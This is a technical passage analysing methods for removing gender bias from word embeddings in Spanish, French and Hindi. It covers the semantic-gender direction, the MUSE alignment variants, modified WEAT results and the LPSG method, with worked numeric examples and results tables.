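In a hypothetical example with one axis for grammatical gender and one for semantic gender, the pair direction has a grammatical component of 0.389 and a semantic component of 0.921, which matches the reported cosine. *Mesa* (table, feminine) has a grammatical component of −0.6 and no semantic component. *Fuerza* (strength) is also feminine, but people associate it with men, so it has a grammatical component of −0.6 and a semantic component of 0.4.

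| Treatment | *mesa*, grammatical | *mesa*, semantic | *fuerza*, grammatical | *fuerza*, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.600 | 0 | −0.600 | 0.400 |
| Projection along the pair direction | −0.509 | 0.215 | −0.653 | 0.276 |
| Projection along d_s without rescaling | −0.600 | 0 | −0.600 | 0.061 |
| Projection along u | −0.600 | 0 | −0.600 | 0 |

On the pair direction, *mesa* scores −0.6 × 0.389 ≈ −0.233, which looks like a feminine bias although the word has none. Linear projection removes this score by subtracting −0.233 times the pair direction from the word's vector. This shrinks the grammatical component by 15% and creates a male semantic bias of 0.215. A masculine noun without a stereotype would likewise acquire a female bias.

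With *fuerza*, the two signals partly cancel. Its score on the pair direction is −0.233 + 0.368 = 0.135, much less than its semantic component of 0.4. Projecting out the pair direction leaves more than two thirds of the stereotype in place and makes the word grammatically more feminine.

Projection along u removes the stereotype from *fuerza* and leaves *mesa* alone. Neither word's grammatical component changes, because u is at right angles to d_g. This holds for every word vector w and its projected version w′:

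⟨w′, d_g⟩ = ⟨w, d_g⟩ − ⟨w, u⟩⟨u, d_g⟩ = ⟨w, d_g⟩.

The guarantee covers only the direction that LDA found, so the projection can still damage any grammatical information outside that direction.

Real Spanish vectors contain similar cases. When Zhou and colleagues plotted common nouns on the two directions in their workshop paper, most lay near zero on the semantic direction, with masculine and feminine nouns on opposite sides of the grammatical one. *Perfume* (perfume, masculine) and *flor* (flower, feminine) both leaned towards the female side of the semantic direction. *Perfume* is therefore grammatically masculine with a female association, the reverse of *fuerza*.

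### Rules for changing the vectors

The semantic-gender direction separates semantic gender from grammatical gender, but it doesn't determine which words should lose their semantic component. Words such as *madre* (mother) should keep it because gender is part of their meaning, so Zhou and colleagues apply different rules to inanimate and paired nouns.

An inanimate noun should have no semantic gender, so linear projection along u removes its entire semantic component. Zhou and colleagues also describe this as minimising the inner product of w and d_s, but the target is zero. Literal minimisation would make the inner product as negative as possible.

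The two forms of a paired noun should keep a semantic component, because *enfermero* refers to a man and *enfermera* to a woman. Zhou and colleagues ask only that the two forms be symmetric. In the original Spanish vectors, the two forms of occupation words were about equally far from zero on the grammatical direction, but on the semantic direction the feminine forms were farther towards the female side than the masculine forms were towards the male side. Zhou and colleagues treat this imbalance as the bias to remove.

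Let m, f and a be the components along u of the masculine form, the feminine form and an anchor, which stands for the gender-neutral position. Symmetry means that both forms are equally far from the anchor:

|m − a| = |f − a|.

When the forms lie on opposite sides of the anchor, as they usually do, this is equivalent to m + f − 2a = 0, meaning that the anchor is the midpoint between them. The program can meet this condition by adding a − (m + f) ÷ 2 to both components. Suppose *enfermero* is at 0.3 and *enfermera* at −0.5, with the anchor at zero. Their midpoint is −0.1, so both words move by 0.1 in the male direction, to 0.4 and −0.4, and remain 0.8 apart.

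A program could also achieve symmetry by moving only one of the words, but the results in the workshop paper indicate that both moved by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues report the summed association of masculine occupation words with male words, and of feminine occupation words with female words. The two sums were 0.4633 and 1.3339 before debiasing, and 0.9245 and 0.8727 after shifting towards zero. Both pairs add up to 1.797, as do those for every other variant in the paper. Moving both forms equally keeps the total constant because one sum gains what the other loses.

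The shift has a simple interpretation if both forms share the occupation's stereotype. Their components are then t + k and t − k, where t represents the stereotype and k the difference in sex. The midpoint is t, so shifting it to zero removes the stereotype and keeps the difference in sex. Real midpoints are harder to interpret because feminine forms lay farther out for occupations in general, which could reflect how people write about women as well as stereotypes about a particular job. The shift removes both without distinguishing between them.

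Even with the corrected direction, the equalising step in hard debiasing would wrongly remove the grammatical difference between paired words, because it replaces everything outside that direction with the average of the two words. If *enfermero* has a grammatical component of 0.6 and *enfermera* one of −0.6, equalising them along u would give both a grammatical component of zero. The shift leaves these components unchanged and also preserves any other difference in meaning or usage between the words.

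Both rules need word lists that identify which nouns name things and which masculine and feminine forms are pairs. Some nouns for people fit neither rule, such as French *médecin* (doctor), which has only a masculine form. Zhou and colleagues leave such words out.

### Using English as a reference

Zhou and colleagues also try using English occupation words such as *nurse*, which have a single form, instead of zero as the neutral anchors for the Spanish and French pairs. This requires the vectors of both languages to be in the same space, because the coordinates of separately trained vectors don't correspond to each other.

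For this they use vectors from MUSE, a method introduced in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). It learns a matrix W that moves the vectors of one language so that words land close to their translations. A step known as Procrustes refinement then takes matching words, with vectors x₁, x₂ and so on in one language and y₁, y₂ and so on in the other, and looks for the W that makes

‖Wx₁ − y₁‖² + ‖Wx₂ − y₂‖² + …

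as small as possible. W must be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the whole space but cannot stretch it.

In the shared space, the grammatical-gender direction still comes from the Spanish or French nouns alone. For the semantic-gender direction, Zhou and colleagues combine the definitional pairs of both languages, then subtract the grammatical component. English pairs contain almost no grammatical gender, so including them should reduce that component even before the subtraction.

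They compare five variants:

| Variant | English vectors | What happens to paired nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Shift_Ori | not needed | shifted until symmetric around zero |
| Shift_EN | original | shifted until symmetric around the English word |
| De-Align | debiased before alignment | no shift |
| Hybrid_Ori | debiased before alignment | shifted until symmetric around zero |
| Hybrid_EN | debiased before alignment | shifted until symmetric around the debiased English word |

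An English anchor can transfer its own stereotype to the words being debiased. Suppose *nurse* has a semantic component of −0.2, *enfermero* 0.3 and *enfermera* −0.5. Shift_EN would move both Spanish words by −0.1, to 0.2 and −0.6, making them symmetric around *nurse* but farther towards the female side than before. The workshop paper used English anchors that were already debiased, but the later paper uses debiased anchors only in Hybrid_EN.

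De-Align applies hard debiasing to the English vectors and then aligns the Spanish or French vectors with them. Both *enfermero* and *enfermera* translate as *nurse*. If *nurse* no longer leans towards the female side, Zhou and colleagues expect the alignment to place the two Spanish words more symmetrically around it.

The orthogonality of W limits what De-Align can achieve. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (2019) lists MUSE among the methods restricted to orthogonal maps, and *As Good as New* (2020) explains that such maps preserve the relations within a language. For any two Spanish vectors x and y,

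⟨Wx, Wy⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩.

De-Align can therefore bring *enfermero* closer to *nurse*, but it cannot change how close *enfermero* is to *hombre* or *enfermera* to *mujer*. It also cannot treat occupations separately, because it applies one rotation to the whole vocabulary. This matches the workshop results, in which De-Align left the two association sums for Spanish occupations unchanged to four decimal places, at 0.4633 and 1.3339, but considerably reduced the gap between masculine and feminine forms in a translation task.

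The hybrid variants therefore add a shift after the alignment to correct relations within Spanish or French as well as relations to English. The shift is anchored either at zero or at the debiased English words. These anchors can differ because hard debiasing removes a neutral English word's component along the English gender direction, while the semantic-gender direction in the shared space also draws on Spanish or French pairs and has had its grammatical component removed. A debiased *nurse* therefore may not be at zero on it. In the workshop paper, the association sums were 0.93 and 0.87 with zero as the anchor. With the debiased English words they were 0.57 and 1.23, which left most of the original imbalance in place.

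## What the correction changed in Spanish and French

Zhou and colleagues tested their five variants on fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, using the MUSE versions that share a space with English. The test words are mainly occupations with a masculine and a feminine form, 58 pairs in Spanish and 23 in French. The tests measure how evenly the vectors treat the two forms and whether the vectors remain useful for other purposes, but not how much the grammatical correction contributes.

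### Nouns on the two axes

Zhou and colleagues first plotted randomly selected Spanish words on the grammatical and semantic directions. Most inanimate nouns, including the masculine *mapa* (map) and the feminine *cuchara* (spoon), lay near zero on the semantic axis. A successful subtraction should produce this result, since the objects these nouns name have no sex. Feminine occupation words lay farther from zero on the semantic axis than masculine ones, and the shift is meant to correct this imbalance.

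English words in the shared space show the same imbalance. *Abogado* (male lawyer) is closer to *lawyer* than *abogada* (female lawyer) is. *Nurse* is closer to the feminine *enfermera* than to the masculine *enfermero*. But after hard debiasing of the English vectors, the English occupation words in the plot were closer to the masculine forms. One possible reason is that Spanish also uses masculine forms for people of unspecified sex, so *abogado* appears in more general contexts than *abogada*.

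### The modified WEAT

An ordinary WEAT that compared masculine with feminine occupation words would give a high score simply because *enfermero* refers to a man and *enfermera* to a woman. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare only the strength of the two associations. Let X be the masculine forms, Y the feminine forms, and A and B translated lists of male and female words. With s as the association score from WEAT, the modified WEAT (MWEAT) is

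| |sum of s(x, A, B) over X| − |sum of s(y, A, B) over Y| |.

The result is zero if the masculine forms are as strongly associated with male words as the feminine forms are with female words.

| Vectors | Spanish difference | Spanish p-value | French difference | French p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.69 | 0.000 | 2.34 | 0.000 |
| Shift_Ori | 0.31 | 0.113 | 0.24 | 0.147 |
| Shift_EN | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
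| De-Align | 3.57 | 0.001 | 2.34 | 0.002 |
| Hybrid_Ori | 0.31 | 0.733 | 0.24 | 0.529 |
| Hybrid_EN | 2.25 | 0.002 | 1.18 | 0.091 |

Shifting towards zero removed about 90% of the difference in both languages. The total differences are not comparable between languages because they grow with the number of words. Before the correction, the difference per occupation was about 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French, so the French forms were less balanced.

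The shift was almost certain to reduce the MWEAT difference greatly, because it centres each pair on the semantic-gender direction, and MWEAT measures balance along a similar direction, from the average female word to the average male word. If the two directions were identical, the difference would fall close to zero. The remaining 0.31 is probably mostly due to the mismatch between them.

There is some evidence that MWEAT captures stereotypes. Without the outer absolute value, it gives each Spanish occupation a score that shows which way the pair leans. These scores correlate with the English WEAT scores for the same occupations (rank correlation 0.45, p = 0.0004). The words for *nurse* and *mathematician* lean the same way in both languages, while those for *chef* lean in opposite directions.

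Hybrid_Ori and Shift_Ori leave the same difference to four decimal places, and both have p-values above 0.05. Zhou and colleagues single out Hybrid_Ori because its p-values are well above that threshold. A non-significant p-value means only that random regroupings of the words often produce a difference at least as large. It does not show that the bias is gone, and a higher p-value does not mean less bias. In French, for example, Hybrid_EN leaves a difference of 1.18 with a p-value of 0.091, while Shift_EN leaves a difference of 0.39 with a p-value of 0.001.

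MWEAT's use of absolute values makes its p-values even harder to interpret. Suppose two masculine forms score 0.3 and 0.2 and two feminine forms score −0.5 and −0.4. The totals are 0.5 and −0.9, so their absolute values differ by 0.4. WEAT's permutation test moves words between the sets. One regrouping gives totals of −0.1 and −0.3, whose absolute values differ by 0.2. No regrouping can exceed 0.4, because the difference is largest whenever the two totals have opposite signs, as they do for the real sets. The p-value then depends on how the program treats ties, and tiny rounding errors can break them. This might explain how the same difference came with p-values of 0.113 and 0.733, but Zhou and colleagues describe their procedure only as a one-sided permutation test, which is too little detail to confirm it.

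### Similarity and translation

Debiasing did little harm to the vectors' performance on general tests. With Hybrid_Ori, the correlation between cosine similarities and human similarity ratings fell from 0.739 to 0.736 in Spanish and from 0.729 to 0.722 in French. Another test measures how often the first choice among 200,000 candidates is the correct translation, using 1,500 words. This share rose from 79.2% to 80.7% for English to Spanish and from 78.2% to 79.9% for English to French, and did not change for Spanish to English or French to English.

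With De-Align, the shares for translation from English fell to 76.5% and 74.3%. The hybrid variants use the same alignment with debiased English, but their translation scores are identical to those of the shift variants. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why. Both tests cover general vocabulary, so they would reveal severe damage but could easily miss a loss of information about grammatical gender.

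The test most relevant to gender is a translation task based on analogies. Zhou and colleagues combined seven adjectives with every occupation, which gives 406 combinations in Spanish and 161 in French. To translate *doctor* in a feminine context, a program computes *doctor* − *good* + *buena* and ranks the Spanish words by their similarity to the result. The correct answer is *doctora*, or the masculine *doctor* if *bueno* replaces *buena*. The correct answer scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

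| Language and form | Original | Shift_Ori | De-Align | Hybrid_Ori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, masculine | 0.694 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| Spanish, feminine | 0.207 | 0.251 | 0.292 | 0.345 |
| Spanish, gap | 0.487 | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.295 |
| French, masculine | 0.655 | 0.631 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| French, feminine | 0.166 | 0.210 | 0.268 | 0.313 |
| French, gap | 0.489 | 0.421 | 0.393 | 0.327 |

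Hybrid_Ori narrowed the gap considerably in both languages, mainly by improving the feminine translations. The masculine translations became slightly worse, which accounts for about 28% of the narrowing in Spanish and 10% in French. After debiasing, the masculine score was still about twice the feminine one.

Most of the improvement seems to come from debiasing English before alignment rather than from the semantic-gender direction. Shift_Ori, which uses that direction, narrowed the gap by 0.06 in Spanish and 0.07 in French. De-Align, which only debiases English by the older method before aligning the languages, narrowed it by about 0.10 in both. Together, the two reductions roughly equal Hybrid_Ori's in French and are slightly smaller in Spanish.

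### The missing comparison

The results show that the whole procedure improves on the original vectors. They cannot show whether orthogonalising helped, because none of the five variants applies the same rules along the uncorrected pair direction.

The correction may make little difference for occupation words. In the Spanish plot, the masculine and feminine forms are about equally far from zero on the grammatical axis, so their grammatical components cancel at the midpoint. Suppose a pair's midpoint is at −0.1 on the semantic axis and zero on the grammatical axis. The uncorrected pair direction has a semantic component of 0.921 and a grammatical component of 0.389, so the midpoint is at −0.092 on that direction. Moving both words by 0.092 along it would bring the semantic midpoint to about −0.015. This would remove about 85% of the imbalance, but it would also move both words about 0.036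 towards the masculine side of the grammatical axis.

MWEAT might even favour the uncorrected direction, because its Spanish and French lists of male and female words also differ in grammatical gender.

The correction should matter more for inanimate nouns, because projection along the pair direction removes part of their grammatical gender and can give them a false semantic bias. Zhou and colleagues report no scores for these nouns before or after debiasing, and their plot does not show where the nouns would lie on the uncorrected direction. They propose measuring the nouns' bias by the absolute value of s(w, A, B), but this is an ordinary WEAT association and counts grammatical gender as bias.

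A direct test would apply the same rules along the corrected and uncorrected directions, then check how well a classifier can still recover the nouns' grammatical gender and how much stereotype remains. Malik and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected directions in Hindi.

### Bias that remains outside the direction

A more general objection applies to every method that works along a gender direction, corrected or not. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that such methods mostly hide bias, because words with similar stereotypes remain close to one another. If linear projection along g changes two words from w and v to w′ and v′, then

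⟨w, v⟩ = ⟨w′, v′⟩ + ⟨w, g⟩⟨v, g⟩.

Projection removes only the last term, which is usually small. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have an inner product of 0.5 and each has a gender component of −0.2. Removing those components lowers the inner product by 0.04, to 0.46. *Nurse* no longer leans towards *she* but remains close to *receptionist*.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased English words, excluding words on lists of inherently gendered terms. They divided these words into two clusters using k-means, which groups nearby vectors without seeing any labels. In the original vectors, the clusters matched the male and female groups with 99.9% accuracy. After hard debiasing, the accuracy was still 92.5%.

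Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right 98.25% of the time before hard debiasing and 88.88% afterwards. For occupations, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. They warn that a program for screening résumés could still pick up on such patterns and favour men, even if the résumés do not mention sex.

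Some of this clustering reflects the words' topics. The most female-biased words include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-biased include *rookie* and *training camp*. Words about clothing or sport would form groups even if nobody associated them with a sex. So although the gender labels are still easy to recover, an accuracy of 92.5% does not mean that 92.5% of the bias remains.

The test also works in Dutch, whose noun classes do not correspond to male and female. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that hard debiasing barely changed clustering accuracy, which fell from 61.1% to 60.5% in one set of fastText vectors and stayed at or near 100% in three other sets.

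The same test would be misleading in Spanish or French, because the words that score as most male and most female would mostly be masculine and feminine nouns, which k-means could separate by grammar alone. Good debiasing should preserve that separation. Zhou and colleagues make this point and accept that their method may leave some bias in place.

*A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) reports a clustering test on Spanish science and art words. One of its debiasing methods reduced clustering accuracy from 99.8% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Grammatical gender is unlikely to explain the original clusters, because the Spanish translations of the science and art lists consist almost entirely of feminine nouns (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application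 Bias*).

But Lauscher and colleagues' method estimates its direction from differences between science and art words, so it removes the distinction between the two subjects. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that Spanish words lost their gender stereotypes. Lauscher and colleagues note that some groups should remain distinguishable. For example, debiasing might make insect words seem as pleasant as flower words, but it should not make them interchangeable.

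A suitable test for Spanish would hold grammatical gender constant. It could cluster only feminine nouns, using human ratings to label their stereotypes so that grammar does not influence the labels. For occupations, it could cluster the average vector of each pair, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera*, because averaging cancels most of the grammatical difference. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lauscher and colleagues ran such a test. Stereotyped nouns would probably still cluster after linear projection here too, because the equation above also holds for the semantic-gender direction.

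### From embedding scores to applications

Even a good bias score matters only if it reflects how the programs that use the vectors behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this link for WEAT across hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They made vectors more or less biased, either by changing the balance of stereotypical sentences in the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or farther apart after training. They then trained programs on the vectors and measured how much the programs' performance differed between groups.

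In English, they tested hate speech detection and coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with gender bias in coreference with word2vec vectors, but not with fastText vectors. They found no overall relationship in hate speech detection.

For Spanish, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only hate speech detection, because gender marking makes the usual coreference test trivial. They corrected the grammatical imbalance in the translated WEAT lists by replacing many nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific). WEAT scores for gender did not correlate positively with the performance gap under any condition, and with fastText they had a moderate negative correlation with the gap in precision.

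The Spanish result is weaker evidence than the English ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had fewer data points and found it harder to produce vectors with a wide range of WEAT scores. The programs also detected hate speech against women better than other hate speech from the start, so women faced no disadvantage that could be reduced.

The correlation may be missing partly because the tests measure different kinds of bias. WEAT scores from lists about mathematics and the arts, for example, are weak evidence of whether a program assumes that a physician is male. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiment with word lists taken from the application tests, using 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias. WEAT's rank correlation with bias in coreference was 0.83 to 0.91 with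 these lists, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists.

Matching the lists did not help much for hate speech, where the gender correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. A low WEAT score did not guarantee fairness in coreference either. When WEAT was zero, the programs still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

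Neither study tested debiasing by projection. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left it out because Gonen and Goldberg's findings led them to expect it to improve WEAT scores without changing how applications behave. The strong correlations that Katô and Miyao found may therefore not hold for vectors debiased along a gender direction.

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) provide the closest evidence for occupation pairs in Spanish and French. They compare how far each masculine form is from male words with how far its feminine counterpart is from female words, then average the absolute differences over 257 pairs. This measure resembles MWEAT, except that opposite imbalances in different occupations cannot cancel each other out.

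They calculated this score for several versions of fastText vectors. Then they trained a program on each version to predict occupations from short biographies with names and indicators such as gendered pronouns removed. The table compares the bias scores with the average gap between the program's accuracy for women and for men, in percentage points.

| Vectors | Spanish bias score | Spanish accuracy gap | French bias score | French accuracy gap |
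|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0803 | 6.56 | 0.0940 | 11.58 |
| Aligned to English | 0.0889 | 7.13 | 0.1027 | 12.96 |
| Aligned to debiased English | 0.0665 | 5.61 | 0.0905 | 10.84 |
| Aligned to German | 0.0634 | 5.51 | 0.0782 | 12.07 |
| Aligned to the other Romance language | 0.0642 | 4.32 | 0.0768 | 11.23 |

In Spanish, lower bias scores mostly came with smaller accuracy gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.9 over the five versions. The correlation in French is only 0.5, and aligning French to German lowered the bias score but increased the accuracy gap. Five versions per language are too few to establish a relationship, but the Spanish pattern fits Katô and Miyao's finding that scores predict bias better when they concern the same kind of words as the application.

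Aligning to debiased English reduced both measures in both languages, but overall accuracy also fell by about two points in Spanish and nearly three in French. An orthogonal map such as MUSE's could not have changed the bias scores within a language, so Zhao and colleagues must have used a different kind of alignment. Their result therefore does not show that De-Align, which barely changed MWEAT, would also make a program fairer.

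Zhou and colleagues left tests on machine translation to future work. In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) had already tried the older debiasing methods in an English-to-Spanish translation program. Their test sentences have the form "I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as" followed by an occupation. The correct translation of *friend* is *amiga* if the sentence mentions *Mary* or *her*, and *amigo* if it mentions *John* or *him*.

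Without pretrained vectors, the program used *amiga* in 69.5% of the sentences with *Mary*. With hard-debiased vectors in the part that reads the English text, it did so in 99.5%. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the figure was 0% when only that part used them and 90% when the part that writes the Spanish used them too. Because results varied so much without debiasing, it is hard to credit the improvement to debiasing. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà also let the program adjust the vectors during training, so it could have relearned some of the associations that debiasing had removed.

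## Several grammatical-gender directions in Hindi

In an appendix to their Hindi study, Malik and colleagues debiased the same GloVe vectors along an ordinary pair direction and along one corrected for grammar, then measured how much stereotype and how much gender information remained. This comparison is missing for Spanish and French. The corrected method, Linear Projection with Semantic Gender (LPSG), uses up to four grammatical-gender directions instead of one. It projects every word in the vocabulary, including *purush* (man) and *mahila* (woman), whereas Zhou and colleagues removed the semantic component only from inanimate nouns and kept it in paired nouns.

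### Four directions from short lists

Zhou and colleagues used LDA to learn their single direction from about 6,000 labelled nouns. Malik and colleagues instead apply PCA to four kinds of words:

| Direction | Masculine examples | Feminine examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | *gaya* (went), *khelta* (plays) | *gayi*, *khelti* |
| Adjectives | *lamba* (long), *neela* (blue) | *lambi*, *neeli* |
| Titles | *adhyapak* (teacher), *kavi* (poet) | *adhyapika*, *kavitri* |
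| Entities (inanimate nouns) | *taala* (lock), *pahiya* (wheel) | *almaari* (cupboard), *ghadi* (clock) |

The examples come from the paper's WEAT word lists, which contain eight or nine words per gender. The paper gives no separate lists for estimating the directions.

Unlike most nouns, verbs and adjectives often have masculine and feminine forms that mean nearly the same thing. *Lamba* (masculine) and *lambi* (feminine) both mean "long", so subtracting one vector from the other cancels the meaning and leaves mostly grammatical gender agreement. Some semantic gender probably remains, because the subject of a feminine verb such as *gayi* ("went") is often a woman.

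The entities have no such pairs. About a third of the listed nouns name clothes or cloth, so PCA could return an axis that separates clothes from other things. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Malik and colleagues do not report testing their direction on other nouns.

Their experiments on caste and religion show that PCA over an unpaired list can work well or badly. PCA over a mixed list of upper-caste and lower-caste names reduced the WEAT effect size for caste and occupations only from 1.44 to 1.21, while the difference between two names, *ghasiya* and *pandit*, reduced it to 0.78. But PCA over Hindu and Muslim surnames reduced the association with positive and negative adjectives from 1.55 to 0.71, while the difference between two surnames left it at 1.57. PCA probably works when the words differ mainly by group, which may not be true of a list of nouns such as "lock", "shirt" and "cupboard".

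### Subtracting several directions at once

Malik and colleagues correct the pair direction against either the verb and adjective directions or all four. In their appendix, they give the formula for a single direction but do not explain how they extended it to several.

Let p be the pair direction, d_v the verb direction and d_a the adjective direction, each of length 1. The obvious extension subtracts the two components separately:

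p − ⟨p, d_v⟩d_v − ⟨p, d_a⟩d_a.

The inner product of this result with d_v is

⟨p, d_v⟩ − ⟨p, d_v⟩ − ⟨p, d_a⟩⟨d_a, d_v⟩ = −⟨p, d_a⟩⟨d_a, d_v⟩.

If p overlaps with d_a, this is zero only when d_a and d_v are perpendicular. They probably are not, since both reflect the same grammatical distinction. The formula subtracts any shared component twice.

Suppose d_v = (1, 0, 0), d_a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and p = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707). The components of p are 0.5 along d_v and 0.7 along d_a. Subtracting both leaves (−0.56, 0.08, 0.707), whose component along the verb direction d_v is −0.56, slightly larger in magnitude than before and with the opposite sign. Removing the component along d_v first and then the remaining component along d_a still leaves −0.24 along d_v.

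With four directions, the error can grow. If each pair has cosine similarity c and p has a component of t along each direction, subtracting the four components separately leaves a component of −3ct along each. With c = 0.8, its magnitude is 2.4 times that of the original component.

The correct procedure removes the whole span of the directions, meaning every vector that some combination of them can produce. In the example, the span is all vectors whose third coordinate is zero. Orthogonalising d_a against d_v gives (0, 0.6, 0), which is rescaled to (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the components of p along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then leaves (0, 0, 0.707), which is at right angles to both original directions.

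The mistake would damage the words that the correction is meant to protect. For example, projection along the correct direction leaves a masculine verb form at (0.5, 0, 0) unchanged. Projection along the uncorrected p reduces its first coordinate to 0.375. Projection along the rescaled result of separate subtraction reduces it to 0.31, so the faulty correction damages this word more than no correction would.

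Rescaling matters more here than with one direction, because removing each further direction can shorten the vector that remains. The vector (0, 0, 0.707) has a squared length of 0.5, so linear projection without rescaling would remove only half of each word's component along it. Malik and colleagues don't mention rescaling. If they left it out, LPSG would remove less bias for a reason unrelated to separating grammar from meaning.

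### Whether titles are grammar or meaning

*Adhyapak* and *adhyapika* differ in grammatical gender, but they also refer to a male and a female teacher, just as *ladka* and *ladki* refer to a boy and a girl, and Spanish *enfermero* and *enfermera* to a male and a female nurse. PCA over such pairs therefore gives a direction that mixes grammatical and semantic gender, as the pair direction does, and subtracting it removes both.

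Let the first coordinate be semantic gender and the second grammatical gender. Suppose the pair direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the title direction, which is slightly more grammatical, is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Orthogonalising the pair direction against the title direction leaves (0.224, −0.168), which rescales to (0.8, −0.6). This direction still contains grammatical gender, but with the opposite sign. Removing it from *ghar* (house, masculine) would move the word from (0, 0.75) to (0.36, 0.48), so the word would lose more than a third of its grammatical component and gain a male association. Removing the uncorrected pair direction would cause the same grammatical loss and add an equally strong female association instead.

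If the correction also removes a purely grammatical direction, such as (0, 1), the two removed directions span both coordinates and nothing remains of the pair direction. In real vectors with 300 coordinates, something always remains, but it may reflect the particular family words on the list more than gender.

Titles should therefore not be among the grammatical directions. Zhou and colleagues treat such pairs as words to balance. The version of LPSG that uses only verbs and adjectives is the better test of the idea.

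### What the projections removed and kept

Malik and colleagues compared LPSG with linear projection along two uncorrected directions. One is the difference between *naari* (woman) and *nar* (man), and the other comes from PCA over a list of gendered word pairs. They also tried hard debiasing, once with word pairs translated from English and once with pairs of verb forms added. The table shows WEAT effect sizes against male and female words. Ideally, the effect sizes in the first three rows would fall to zero and those in the other four would not change.

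| Test | Original | *naari*–*nar* | Plain PCA | Hard debiasing | Hard debiasing with verbs | LPSG, verbs and adjectives | LPSG, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and arts | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Science and arts | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Stereotyped adjectives | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gendered verbs | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.12 | −1.18 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
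| Gendered adjectives | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Entities | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Titles | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 1.19 | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.91 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that both versions of LPSG were competitive at removing bias and the best at retaining gender information. The second claim is nearly right, since LPSG has the highest or joint-highest score in every retention test except the one for verbs, where *naari*–*nar* kept the full 1.87.

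The first claim is overstated. LPSG kept slightly more gender information than plain PCA, but both versions of it left more bias in all three tests. Averaged over those tests, the effect size fell by 54% with plain PCA, 45% with *naari*–*nar*, 39% with LPSG on verbs and adjectives, and 31% with LPSG on all four directions. After LPSG, the association for maths and arts was still statistically significant (p = 0.03 and 0.02).

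More bias may have remained because the verb and adjective directions contain some semantic gender, which LPSG then preserves. Adding titles should make this worse, and the version with all four directions did leave more bias in two of the three tests. Grammar in the test lists probably does not explain the extra bias. Three of the eight maths words and three of the eight arts words are feminine nouns, for example *sankhya* (number) and *kavita* (poem). The science test has two feminine nouns on each side, and nearly all the stereotyped adjectives have a single form for both genders.

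Chance could also explain these results, because each list has only seven or eight words. The two tests that involve arts words are not independent, since they share seven of their eight arts words and most of their male and female words. Malik and colleagues give a p-value for each score but not for the differences between methods, and a gap such as that between 0.77 and 0.95 could easily depend on a few words.

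Malik and colleagues write that they built their own word lists because translations of the English lists showed no significant bias. The translations gave an effect size of only 0.27 for science and arts. The new lists fit Hindi usage better, and words like *NASA* and *Shakespeare* make poor test items in Hindi. But writing new lists after a weak result also makes a strong one more likely, so the starting value of 1.13 may be too high.

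They repeated the comparison with the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT), which places each test word in short sentences such as "this is ..." and compares the sentence vectors. Plain PCA again left less bias than LPSG on verbs and adjectives (0.78 against 0.96 for maths and arts, and 0.07 against 0.26 for science and arts). The difference in retention was clearer than in WEAT. The score for verbs fell from 1.84 to 1.67 with plain PCA and to 1.80 with LPSG. SEAT uses the same vectors and test words, so it adds little independent evidence. Its p-values are smaller partly because each word appears in up to eight sentences.

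### Retention scores near the maximum

The retention scores for verbs and titles start close to 2, the maximum of the effect size, and near the maximum the scale is compressed. Suppose the association scores of the masculine forms average δ and those of the feminine forms average −δ, with a standard deviation of σ within each list. Then

d = 2δ ÷ √(δ² + σ²).

LPSG's advantage in retention is larger than it appears from the effect sizes. For verbs, the original effect size of 1.87 corresponds to δ ÷ σ ≈ 2.6, plain PCA's 1.79 to about 2.0, and LPSG's 1.85 to about 2.4. Plain PCA therefore reduced the separation of the verb forms, relative to their spread, by roughly a quarter, although the effect size fell by only 4%. For entities, the ratio fell from 0.69 to 0.57 with plain PCA and barely changed with LPSG.

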